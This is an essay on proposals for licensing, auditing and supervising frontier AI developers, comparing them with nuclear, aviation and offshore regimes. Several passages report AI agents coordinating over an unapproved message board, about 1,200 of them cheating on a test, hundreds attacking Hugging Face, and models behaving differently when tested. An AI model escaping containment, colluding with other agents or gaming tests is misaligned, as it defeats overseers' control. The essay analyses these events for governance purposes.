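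Adam Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. He works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his fuller argument as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that a company that has seen a rival lose its best models will treat a government request as an order. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but he objects to a president having that power without rules from Congress.

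No law required OpenAI to wait, so it did not strictly need a licence. Just Security, another legal website, argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit that the government had no plausible authority from Congress to impose. But OpenAI would have had to launch first and then win in court, perhaps with its model offline in the meantime. Conner is right about the arrangement's effect on a cautious company, though a determined one could still challenge it.

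| | European Union | California and New York | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the standard** | The EU in the AI Act, with detail from the code of practice | Each large developer, on subjects that the law lists | The administration, in a framework it has not published |
| **Who checks** | The developer and the Commission's AI Office | State officials, mostly from what developers publish and report | Federal agencies, if the developer gives them access |
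| **What a breach costs** | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for later breaches in New York | No stated penalty, but possibly the loss of a model's market |
| **Who can stop the work** | The Commission can remove a model from the EU market | Nobody under these laws | The Commerce Department, if courts accept its use of export law |

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

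Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration had finished its framework for early access by the 1 August deadline but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when it would apply. The group Protect Democracy sued for the text. On 30 October the government told the group that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and that all were exempt from release. They included a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

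Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and a description of the most dangerous abilities could help an attacker. But these risks don't justify hiding how long a review takes, who makes the decision or what a company can do after a bad result. Britain's offshore regulator publishes what a safety case must contain, so an operator knows what it has to prove. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that the big companies got to see the American framework while open-source developers were mostly left out. Small developers may therefore have to guess at the rules.

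The government gave Anthropic few reasons for the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. People could therefore suspect other motives. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but the government can't easily rule that out without publishing its reasons.

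Arbitrary penalties also do less for safety. In the example of the two companies, a company that breaks its pledge pays a penalty P with probability q. Suppose the enforcer sometimes penalizes a company that has kept its pledge as well, with probability r. Keeping the pledge now pays only if

(q − r)P > 1

With a penalty of 5 and a q of 0.25, the pledge holds if careful companies are never punished, because 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. If careful companies also face a 10% chance of punishment, the result falls to (0.25 − 0.10) × 5 = 0.75, and both companies do better by breaking the pledge. They might gain even more by putting the money saved toward good relations with the White House.

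A company that loses its licence under an ordinary safety law can usually go to court. Nuclear plant owners can challenge the NRC's decisions, and the EU's courts can cancel or reduce the Commission's fines. The June executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The export-control statute goes further by exempting the department's decisions from the usual law on judicial review, although a company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

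Anthropic complied and said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June and argued that giving people access to a model is not an export. The government lifted the controls a week later.

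## Proposals for licensing, auditing and a supervised standards body for AI

The Commerce Department had no published rules for judging AI models when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. That year, politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies proposed more orderly ways for outsiders to check a model and, if necessary, stop it.

### Licensing since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. That September, Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal and Republican Senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies building models as advanced as GPT-4. Congress did not pass such a law. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring companies to get approval before a release would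 be disastrous.

Most of the 2026 proposals would instead let the government block models. Amodei called for this power and for compulsory testing in an essay on 10 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give the government a similar power.

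A company that needs a licence has to wait for the authority's approval, whereas a company subject only to a blocking power can go ahead unless the authority objects in time. An understaffed authority would therefore delay every model if it issued licences, but would let dangerous models through if it had only a blocking power.

### What a permit would require

A government could require a permit at any of three points, and it would know more at each one.

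| Permit needed before | What the regulator could examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Planned computing power, security, results from smaller models | The finished model has abilities nobody predicted |
| **Internal use** | Tests of the trained model and the controls around it | The model does harm during training or testing |
| **Release** | Full test results and safeguards against misuse | The model escapes, or someone steals it, before release |

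OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so requiring a permit only for release would not have prevented the break-in. A training permit would have come early enough, but the regulator would have had no finished model to examine. One solution is to require two permits, as American nuclear law traditionally did for building a reactor and then for running it. The first would cover the company's security and containment measures, and the second would cover the model itself.

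The company would apply with a safety case, as oil companies do in British waters. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe several arguments a developer could make, including that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. All three are now hard to prove, given Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests, the gap in its monitoring and its models' attacks on real targets.

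Critics of licensing can reasonably say that a regulator shouldn't hold up products on the strength of such immature tests. But a mediocre test can still be useful. Suppose 10 models out of 100 are dangerous, and a test flags 8 of those 10 but also 18 of the 90 safe ones. If the regulator refuses every flagged model, it licenses 74, of which 2 are dangerous:

2 / 74 ≈ 2.7%, compared with 10% without the test

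The test also delays 18 safe models, which is justified if a dangerous one could kill thousands of people, but probably not if it could only embarrass its developer. If developers learn what is in the test and train their models to pass, it might flag only 2 of the 10 dangerous models. The regulator would then license 80 models, 8 of them dangerous. That is 10%, the same share as before testing, so the test would delay safe models without making a licensed model less likely to be dangerous. Keeping the questions secret may therefore matter as much as improving them.

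### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed American bill, in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two committees and lists no further action as of early September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) wouldn't make companies get approval to train or release a model, though large developers would have to register and pay a fee. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with the developer's size:

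| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Any frontier developer** | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| **Large** | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor each year to check this |
| **Very large** | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

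The verifier has a broader job than the auditors in the September accord, who check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. At least every six months, it must send a report to the government and the company at the same time. If it finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model's development, internal use or release.

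According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Such orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic lacked these protections in June. An administration might still try to avoid them by giving a different reason for its order.

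The bill's test for acceptable risk is weak. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $300 billion to the world and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $100 billion. The model would pass even if the developer left out a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the chance of disaster and so prevent $50 billion in expected losses. Britain's offshore rule would require the safeguard because its cost is small compared with the harm it prevents. Commerce could close this gap when it writes the minimum requirements for frameworks.

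The coverage also has two gaps. A company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so one that spent $20 billion on a model for its own use and sold almost nothing would not qualify. The secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but it would have no auditor to warn of a danger. Commerce can raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

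The thresholds partly address the objection that regulation keeps out new firms. A safety programme that costs $20 million a year is a heavy burden for a company with $50 million to spend, but a trivial one for Google. Under the bill, the smaller company would mainly have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on frontier AI, so it would displace much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Developers would gain most from a single set of rules. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing, and that a federal law must replace it. He was responding to Senator Maria Cantwell's call for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, which Stiffler (2026) describes in *Sen. Maria Cantwell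 outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate to let states go further than federal law. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum. The case for letting states go further is stronger while federal regulators are under political pressure. The bill partly addresses this concern by letting state attorneys general receive the verifiers' reports and sue developers themselves.

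### What an AI audit would examine

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the verifiers' methods to later regulations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) offers a fuller design. Under it, auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1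 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

Auditors would need access to a company's staff, the internals of its models, its training processes, and records of how it uses its computing power. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises. A change to a model can make an audit out of date within days, so auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true.

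### Who should choose and pay the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for future fees has a reason to overlook its problems. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, then collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year.

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the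 new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the choice of auditor mattered by itself. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI model, and an independent auditor can still be wrong. But the results are a good reason not to let AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, which the September accord allows.

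Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants in 2002, after Enron. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems, such as METR and the AI Underwriting Company, and these organizations could get more business if audits became compulsory.

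The FRONTIER Act adopts some of these safeguards. Commerce would license the verifiers and set rules on conflicts of interest. It would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that approved models that turned out not to be safe enough. But the developer would still choose its verifier. Commerce could instead collect the fees and assign the verifiers, as the economists did in Gujarat. This would be harder at first, while few firms are qualified.

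The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a single claim could bankrupt any auditor, and few would take the work. Under this rule, however, a careless verifier could lose its licence but would not have to pay damages for the catastrophe.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create a standards body for AI like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. The industry funds it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

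In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the standards body choose benchmarks and treat any model that scores above certain thresholds as frontier-class. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

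Benchmark scores track danger better than computing power does, but nobody knows a model's score until after some training, so scores are less useful for deciding who needs permission to start training. The 30-day review also comes too late to prevent accidents during testing.

Much of the industry liked the plan. Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised it. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites a report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. However, the September accord did not create a separate body to test models or an agency to supervise such a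 body.

A government regulator would have to oversee the body for legal as well as practical reasons. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC could review the decision, because private bodies can't use government power without supervision. Congress would therefore need to choose an agency to approve the AI body's rules and hear appeals. Hassabis says the federal government should oversee the body but doesn't say which agency should do it.

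Regulatory capture is the obvious danger, since the companies would provide most of the money and help design the first tests. Hassabis wants independent experts on the board, and he wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests. Compulsory fees would also help, because a company couldn't withhold its money after a bad result. Still, two layers of oversight can both fail, as when FINRA and the SEC missed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud even though the SEC had received detailed warnings.

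Google would probably gain from the plan, because its other income makes a 30-day wait easier for it than for a start-up that needs the revenue. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, but this protects small developers only until they become serious rivals.

He would apply the same tests to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers would find the tests harder to pass because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall every copy. A company that keeps its weights can block a dangerous request or withdraw the model. Supporters of open models reply that publishing weights lets outside researchers study a model and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. A fair rule would test an open model with its safeguards removed and allow its release if it still wasn't very dangerous. It would allow most open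 models, but it couldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights abroad.

### Amodei's plan to slow development

None of the checks described so far directly limits how fast companies develop AI. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies now have to slow down, for two reasons. AI was speeding up AI development, and in the Hugging Face break-in many AI agents had worked together to attack targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-informed person's forecast, and the break-in itself did little damage.

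Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that the evaluators could check safety practices, report incidents and examine how models are trained. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

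Anthropic committed to the first step, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work. Such evaluators would make broken promises easier to detect, which matters most for a joint slowdown. The precedent is banking, where government examiners work inside large banks. But a 2009 review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by the finance professor David Beim found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks they supervised. Rotating evaluators between companies would help prevent such deference. Another difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, while Anthropic can ask its evaluators to leave.

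The second step needs a government, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. It also needs a way to measure speed. In November Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development completely, but Anthropic revised its threshold for AI-accelerated research twice in 2026 because the threshold was hard to apply. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, although companies could still make progress through better methods.

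An agreed slowdown would also suit whoever was ahead when it began. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic's rivals Altman and Musk nevertheless responded favourably, and Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that Altman had already told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down. Anthropic's self-interest is a reason to let a government set the limits, but it doesn't make the plan wrong.

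The usual objection is that China would catch up. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, such as restricting chip exports. His answer holds only while the lead lasts, and American companies can't know exactly how large the lead is. The objection is weaker against audits and release tests, which take weeks, than against a slowdown of a year or two.

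| | FRONTIER Act | Hassabis's body | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the standard** | Developers, subject to minimum requirements from Commerce | The standards body | Each company at first, then companies and governments together |
| **Who checks** | Auditors and licensed verifiers hired by the developer | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Outside evaluators working inside each company |
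| **What a breach costs** | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Nothing at first, then exclusion from the American market | Mainly bad publicity, until governments make it law |
| **Who can stop the work** | The commerce secretary, for up to 90 days at a time | The body could eventually block a release | The company, until governments set limits |

### Liability and compulsory insurance

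A government can also make companies pay for the harm they do and leave them to decide how to prevent it. The Senate draft that Stan describes includes a duty of care, and Amodei says that obeying safety regulations should not protect a company from being sued. He also thinks liability alone is not enough, and a simple calculation supports this view.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $2.5 billion a year, but the company's expected loss by only $0.25 billion. The company would lose money by buying it, even if courts worked perfectly.

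Compulsory insurance is a partial remedy. Each American nuclear site must carry $500 million in private cover. If the AI company had to insure itself for $50 billion, the insurer would expect to pay out $50 million a year. The safeguard would reduce that by only $25 million, so the saving on the premium alone would not persuade the company to buy the safeguard. But the insurer could refuse cover unless the company passed an audit, much as NEIL uses INPO's ratings of nuclear plants. The insurer would then in effect license companies to operate.

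Insurers would have to set premiums with almost no record of AI disasters, and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly, and to require frontier companies that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Large developers could afford this insurance more easily than new ones, and might find it cheaper to set aside their own money instead if the law allowed that.

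Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote that paper, has proposed elsewhere that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become uninsurable catastrophes. A company would then pay for extreme risks while it still had the money. It would also have a new reason to hide its near misses, so courts would need to set much lower damages for companies that reported an accident promptly and in full.

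## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI

Most of the proposals for AI borrow from schemes that other industries have tried. The table compares those schemes with the ones that covered AI companies by December 2026.

| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What a breach costs | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Space shuttle before 2003** | The programme, which could waive it | Safety staff who depended on the programmes for money | Often only a waiver | In practice, programme managers |
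| **SUBSAFE submarines** | A technical authority outside the programme | A separate verification organization | Limits on depth and manoeuvres | The certifying bodies |
| **INPO** | INPO and the utilities | INPO staff and peers | A poor rating, dearer insurance | Nobody at INPO |
| **NRC** | The NRC | Federal inspectors | Fines, loss of the licence | The NRC |
| **Commercial Aviation Safety Team** | The members jointly | Its own measurement team | Nothing, unless the FAA makes a fix compulsory | Nobody on the team |
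| **FAA approval of the 737 MAX** | The FAA, relying on Boeing's hazard ratings | Mostly Boeing employees | Fines, prosecution, a grounded fleet | The FAA |
| **Responsible Care before 2002** | The trade association | The company itself | Pressure from peers | Nobody |
| **US chemical process-safety rules** | OSHA and the EPA | Company audits, government inspectors | Fines, sometimes prosecution | A court |
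| **US offshore drilling before 2010** | MMS, often using industry standards | MMS | Mostly modest fines | MMS |
| **British offshore safety cases** | Government sets goals, the operator proposes how to meet them | The operator's auditors and HSE | Prosecution, loss of permission | HSE |
| **AI companies' own frameworks** | The company | Mostly its staff | Mainly reputation | The company |
| **AI pledges of 2023 and 2024** | Companies and governments | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity | The company |
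| **Joint Commitment of 2026** | The companies | Staff, a hired auditor, the board | Bad publicity, perhaps the government's displeasure | The company |
| **EU AI Act** | The EU, with detail from a code of practice | The developer and the AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The Commission, within the EU market |
| **California and New York laws** | Each large developer, on required subjects | State officials, mostly from companies' reports | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for later breaches in New York | Nobody |
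| **US federal review of AI models** | The administration, in an unpublished framework | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No stated penalty, possibly a lost market | The Commerce Department, if courts allow it |

Most of the AI schemes look like Responsible Care. The company largely sets its own standard, and nobody outside it can stop the work.

### Conditions that made a difference

Outside inspection helped when somebody could act on the findings. INPO knew for more than two years that Peach Bottom was badly run, but little changed until the NRC shut the plant. Nobody with that kind of power backed Responsible Care's outside certifiers, and economists found no effect from them. The power to act did not help without good information either. MMS could have stopped BP's Macondo well, but it had no rule on how to run the pressure test that the crew misread. SUBSAFE and the British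 offshore regulator have both the information and the power.

Protected reporting gives inspectors information they would otherwise miss, but only about problems somebody has noticed. Pilots, for example, could not report a hazard in software they had never heard of.

Separating safety regulation from industry promotion also matters, as the cases of MMS and the Japanese nuclear regulator show, but it is not enough by itself. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power in 2001, and it still let Davis-Besse run longer to spare the owner an expensive shutdown.

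When one company's accident damages its whole industry, the industry has a reason to set up a safety scheme, but the scheme won't necessarily be strict. Nuclear operators and chemical companies both feared public anger, yet the chemical companies chose a code that nobody enforced.

Different conditions help such schemes get started. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* examines six earlier cases in which private groups restrained a dangerous technology. The two most successful were the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms. Such efforts were more likely when the danger was visible, the field was small and, in most cases, the government seemed ready to step in. Frontier AI now fits this description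 fairly well. Governments usually made the rules official later, but they did not always make them stricter. For example, after companies that make synthetic DNA had agreed on safety standards, the US health department published a weaker document.

### The trouble with famous cases

People study these industries because something went terribly wrong or unusually well. Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", and most of the reforms in the table followed deaths. That timing makes the reforms look more effective than they were, because disasters are rare and another one soon afterwards is unlikely with or without reform.

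Suppose ten industries each have a disaster once in 20 years on average, and each adopts a reform after one. If none of the reforms works, the chance that a given industry gets through the next ten years without another disaster is

e^(−10/20) ≈ 61%

About six of the ten would look like successes. A researcher who studied only those six would find that all had reformed, and might never notice that the other four had too.

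Careful companies that never had an accident are also missing from the record, because inquiries follow accidents. Loke acknowledges a similar problem. He started with 20 leads, spent an hour or two rating each, and ended up with several cases from biotechnology.

Comparisons within one industry suffer least from this problem. The economists in Gujarat assigned pollution auditors at random, and the studies of Responsible Care compared members with non-members. These results support independent auditing and cast doubt on unenforced codes. The arguments for separating safety from promotion and for protected reporting rest much more on a few well-documented cases.

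Accidents can lead to reform even when nobody dies. Three Mile Island injured nobody, yet it led to the creation of INPO and a stricter NRC. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that many people called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot". The breach was serious but did limited damage, much as Three Mile Island did little harm to the public. So far, the breach has led to an accord without penalties and to bills that Congress has not passed.

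### Whether AI companies are hostages of each other

Rees thought nuclear operators policed each other because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Many people in AI now talk in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international system that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They said competition kept any company from slowing down alone. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

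But AI companies compete for the same customers, which most utilities in 1979 did not. Suppose two companies split a market worth 100 equally, and one has an accident. Frightened customers shrink the market by 10%, and some of the rest switch, so that the careful company now has 60% of what is left. It earns

0.6 × 90 = 54

The careful company was earning 50 before the accident, so the accident has helped it. It loses only if the market shrinks by more than a sixth. A catastrophe would probably shrink the market that much, and so would a government that responded by restricting every company, but an embarrassing failure might not.

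The public distinguishes between AI companies, whereas most people could not tell chemical companies apart. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. That dispute was not about an accident, but the app's rise suggests that a company can gain customers by taking a public stand that others do not.

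A catastrophe at one AI company would therefore harm the others too, while an ordinary failure would affect them much less. This gives AI companies a reason to support common rules against the worst risks, but less reason to report a rival's bad habits early or help fix them.

### Recognizing and counting near misses

International aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out. AI has no agreed definition of a near miss. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the existing definitions and found that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has already happened. California's law covers some deception before any harm occurs, but not deception during a test designed to provoke it. Sidhu and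 colleagues also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

Even a company that is looking for warning signs can fail to recognize one. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) write that OpenAI's staff noticed an agent using an unapproved message board in late May 2026. Around 1,200 agents later used a message board to work together on cheating in the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In hindsight, the May sighting looks like a warning similar to the damaged O-rings, but at the time it may have seemed like just another odd thing a model had done.

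Counting incidents is harder still. The British government's hacking test could count as one incident, as ten (the runs in which agents acted against real targets) or as 19 (their separate actions). European rules for computer failures at financial firms partly address this by adding together incidents with the same root cause, and AI regulators could do the same. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of failures by AI agents, follows NASA's practice with pilots' reports. It defines what counts as one incident and makes no claim about how common incidents are.

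The frequency of problems is easier to measure in AI than in aviation. NASA cannot calculate a rate from voluntary reports, but a company that keeps its models' records can search them all and run the same test again. This is how Anthropic could report how often Mythos 5 went beyond its task in the British test. Automatic searches still miss some problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

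Few governments are ready to receive such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Checklists, safety cases and rituals

Kroll and colleagues argue that the lessons of safety science apply to AI, despite its newness, because accidents come from how people, machines and incentives interact, in AI as much as in a refinery. They point out that software companies already manage one kind of risk this way. A team sets an "error budget" for how much a service may fail, such as being offline 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once failures have used up the budget, the team can delay new features. Managers can overrule the team, but doing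 so is deliberately made difficult, and they have to explain it afterwards.

This is good evidence that technology companies can accept limits on launches, but it is a weaker guide to preventing catastrophes. Outages are frequent enough to measure and cost the company money directly, so the budget serves the company's own interest. A company can't set a similar monthly allowance for releasing models that help someone make a biological weapon. Kroll and colleagues accept that the budget method tolerates some failure, while safety engineering tries to prevent defined losses altogether. They also decline to discuss the dangers of hypothetical future AI, so their argument applies better to current systems than to the ones that worry Amodei.

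Experience also comes more slowly in AI research than in the industries with the best records. Staff in the classic high-reliability organizations repeat similar tasks and soon learn of their mistakes. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of research notes on these organizations, suggests that designing new aircraft may be a closer comparison to AI research. But the hazards of aircraft design are also better understood than those of AI. Regulators expect the makers of aircraft and reactors to prove them reliable before building them, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), though no test fully represents the real world.

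Unlike an O-ring, a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. A safety case that relies on the model's good behaviour is therefore hard to trust, but a case based on controls outside the model is easier to check. An ordinary checklist could cover whether a hacking test can reach the internet, who is watching it live and who can switch it off. Checking these things would have caught much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026, and it doesn't require understanding what goes on inside a model.

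Sceptics expect borrowed practices to become rituals, and Kroll and colleagues share much of this worry. They cite the sociological finding that paperwork can turn into "expensive but meaningless rituals". A company may fill in every form and learn nothing, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case. Fixed rules can fail even when people follow them sincerely. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that aviation authorities began requiring companies to manage their own risks systematically because meeting design standards had not prevented accidents with organizational causes.

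A simple way to spot a ritual is to ask whether a bad result has ever changed a decision. Kroll and colleagues similarly say that an organization must agree in advance to treat certain concerns as decisive. By that measure, OpenAI's alignment tests were more than a ritual in September 2026, when poor results led the company to cancel a release.

### What a regulator needs to know

Governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, and companies must then show that they stay within that limit, according to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. Özcan found that AI companies mostly govern themselves. The EU has since gained enforcement powers, but its code still lets each company choose its own limit.

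Regulators in other industries did not know as much as the companies they oversaw, which weakens the objection that officials will never know as much about AI as the companies do. The British offshore regulator makes the operator prove its case, so its specialists need to know enough to find flaws in the operator's argument, which takes less expertise than designing a platform. The World Internet Conference's assessment partly supports the objection, since most of the 24 countries were better at setting up institutions than at technical evaluation. But the UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can find serious faults in a frontier model, although it needs the companies' permission to examine their models.

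Simpson and colleagues would make more use of the companies' own knowledge. They draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and make seven recommendations, five to industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators. They are right that engineers from a rival company may spot what an official would miss, as INPO's peer inspectors often do. But the industry bodies they admire worked alongside the FAA and the NRC, which could ground a plane or close a plant. The Forum has no American regulator with comparable powers to back it, so although it can help its members learn from each other, it can't do much about a member that refuses to.

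### Harm before release

A new drug or aircraft does most of its harm after it reaches customers, so regulators concentrate on the point of release. But AI companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face was carried out mainly by a model that OpenAI's technical report calls an "internal-only research model". The report also says that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have identified the attack as unsafe.

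*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal deployment is so hard for outsiders to oversee. Internal models often have fewer safeguards than released ones and more access to the company's systems. They can change continuously, so there may be no finished version to inspect. They also produce no customer complaints or findings from independent researchers, so regulators rely mostly on what the company tells them.

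The law only partly covers companies' internal use of their AI models. The California and New York laws cover internal use but set no minimum standard for it. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would have been enforceable only once a company released a model. Kwon and Casper read one of the EU Act's research exemptions as covering only systems built and used solely for scientific research. On that reading, the Act would still apply to a model that writes a company's everyday code, although a separate exemption might cover one still in testing.

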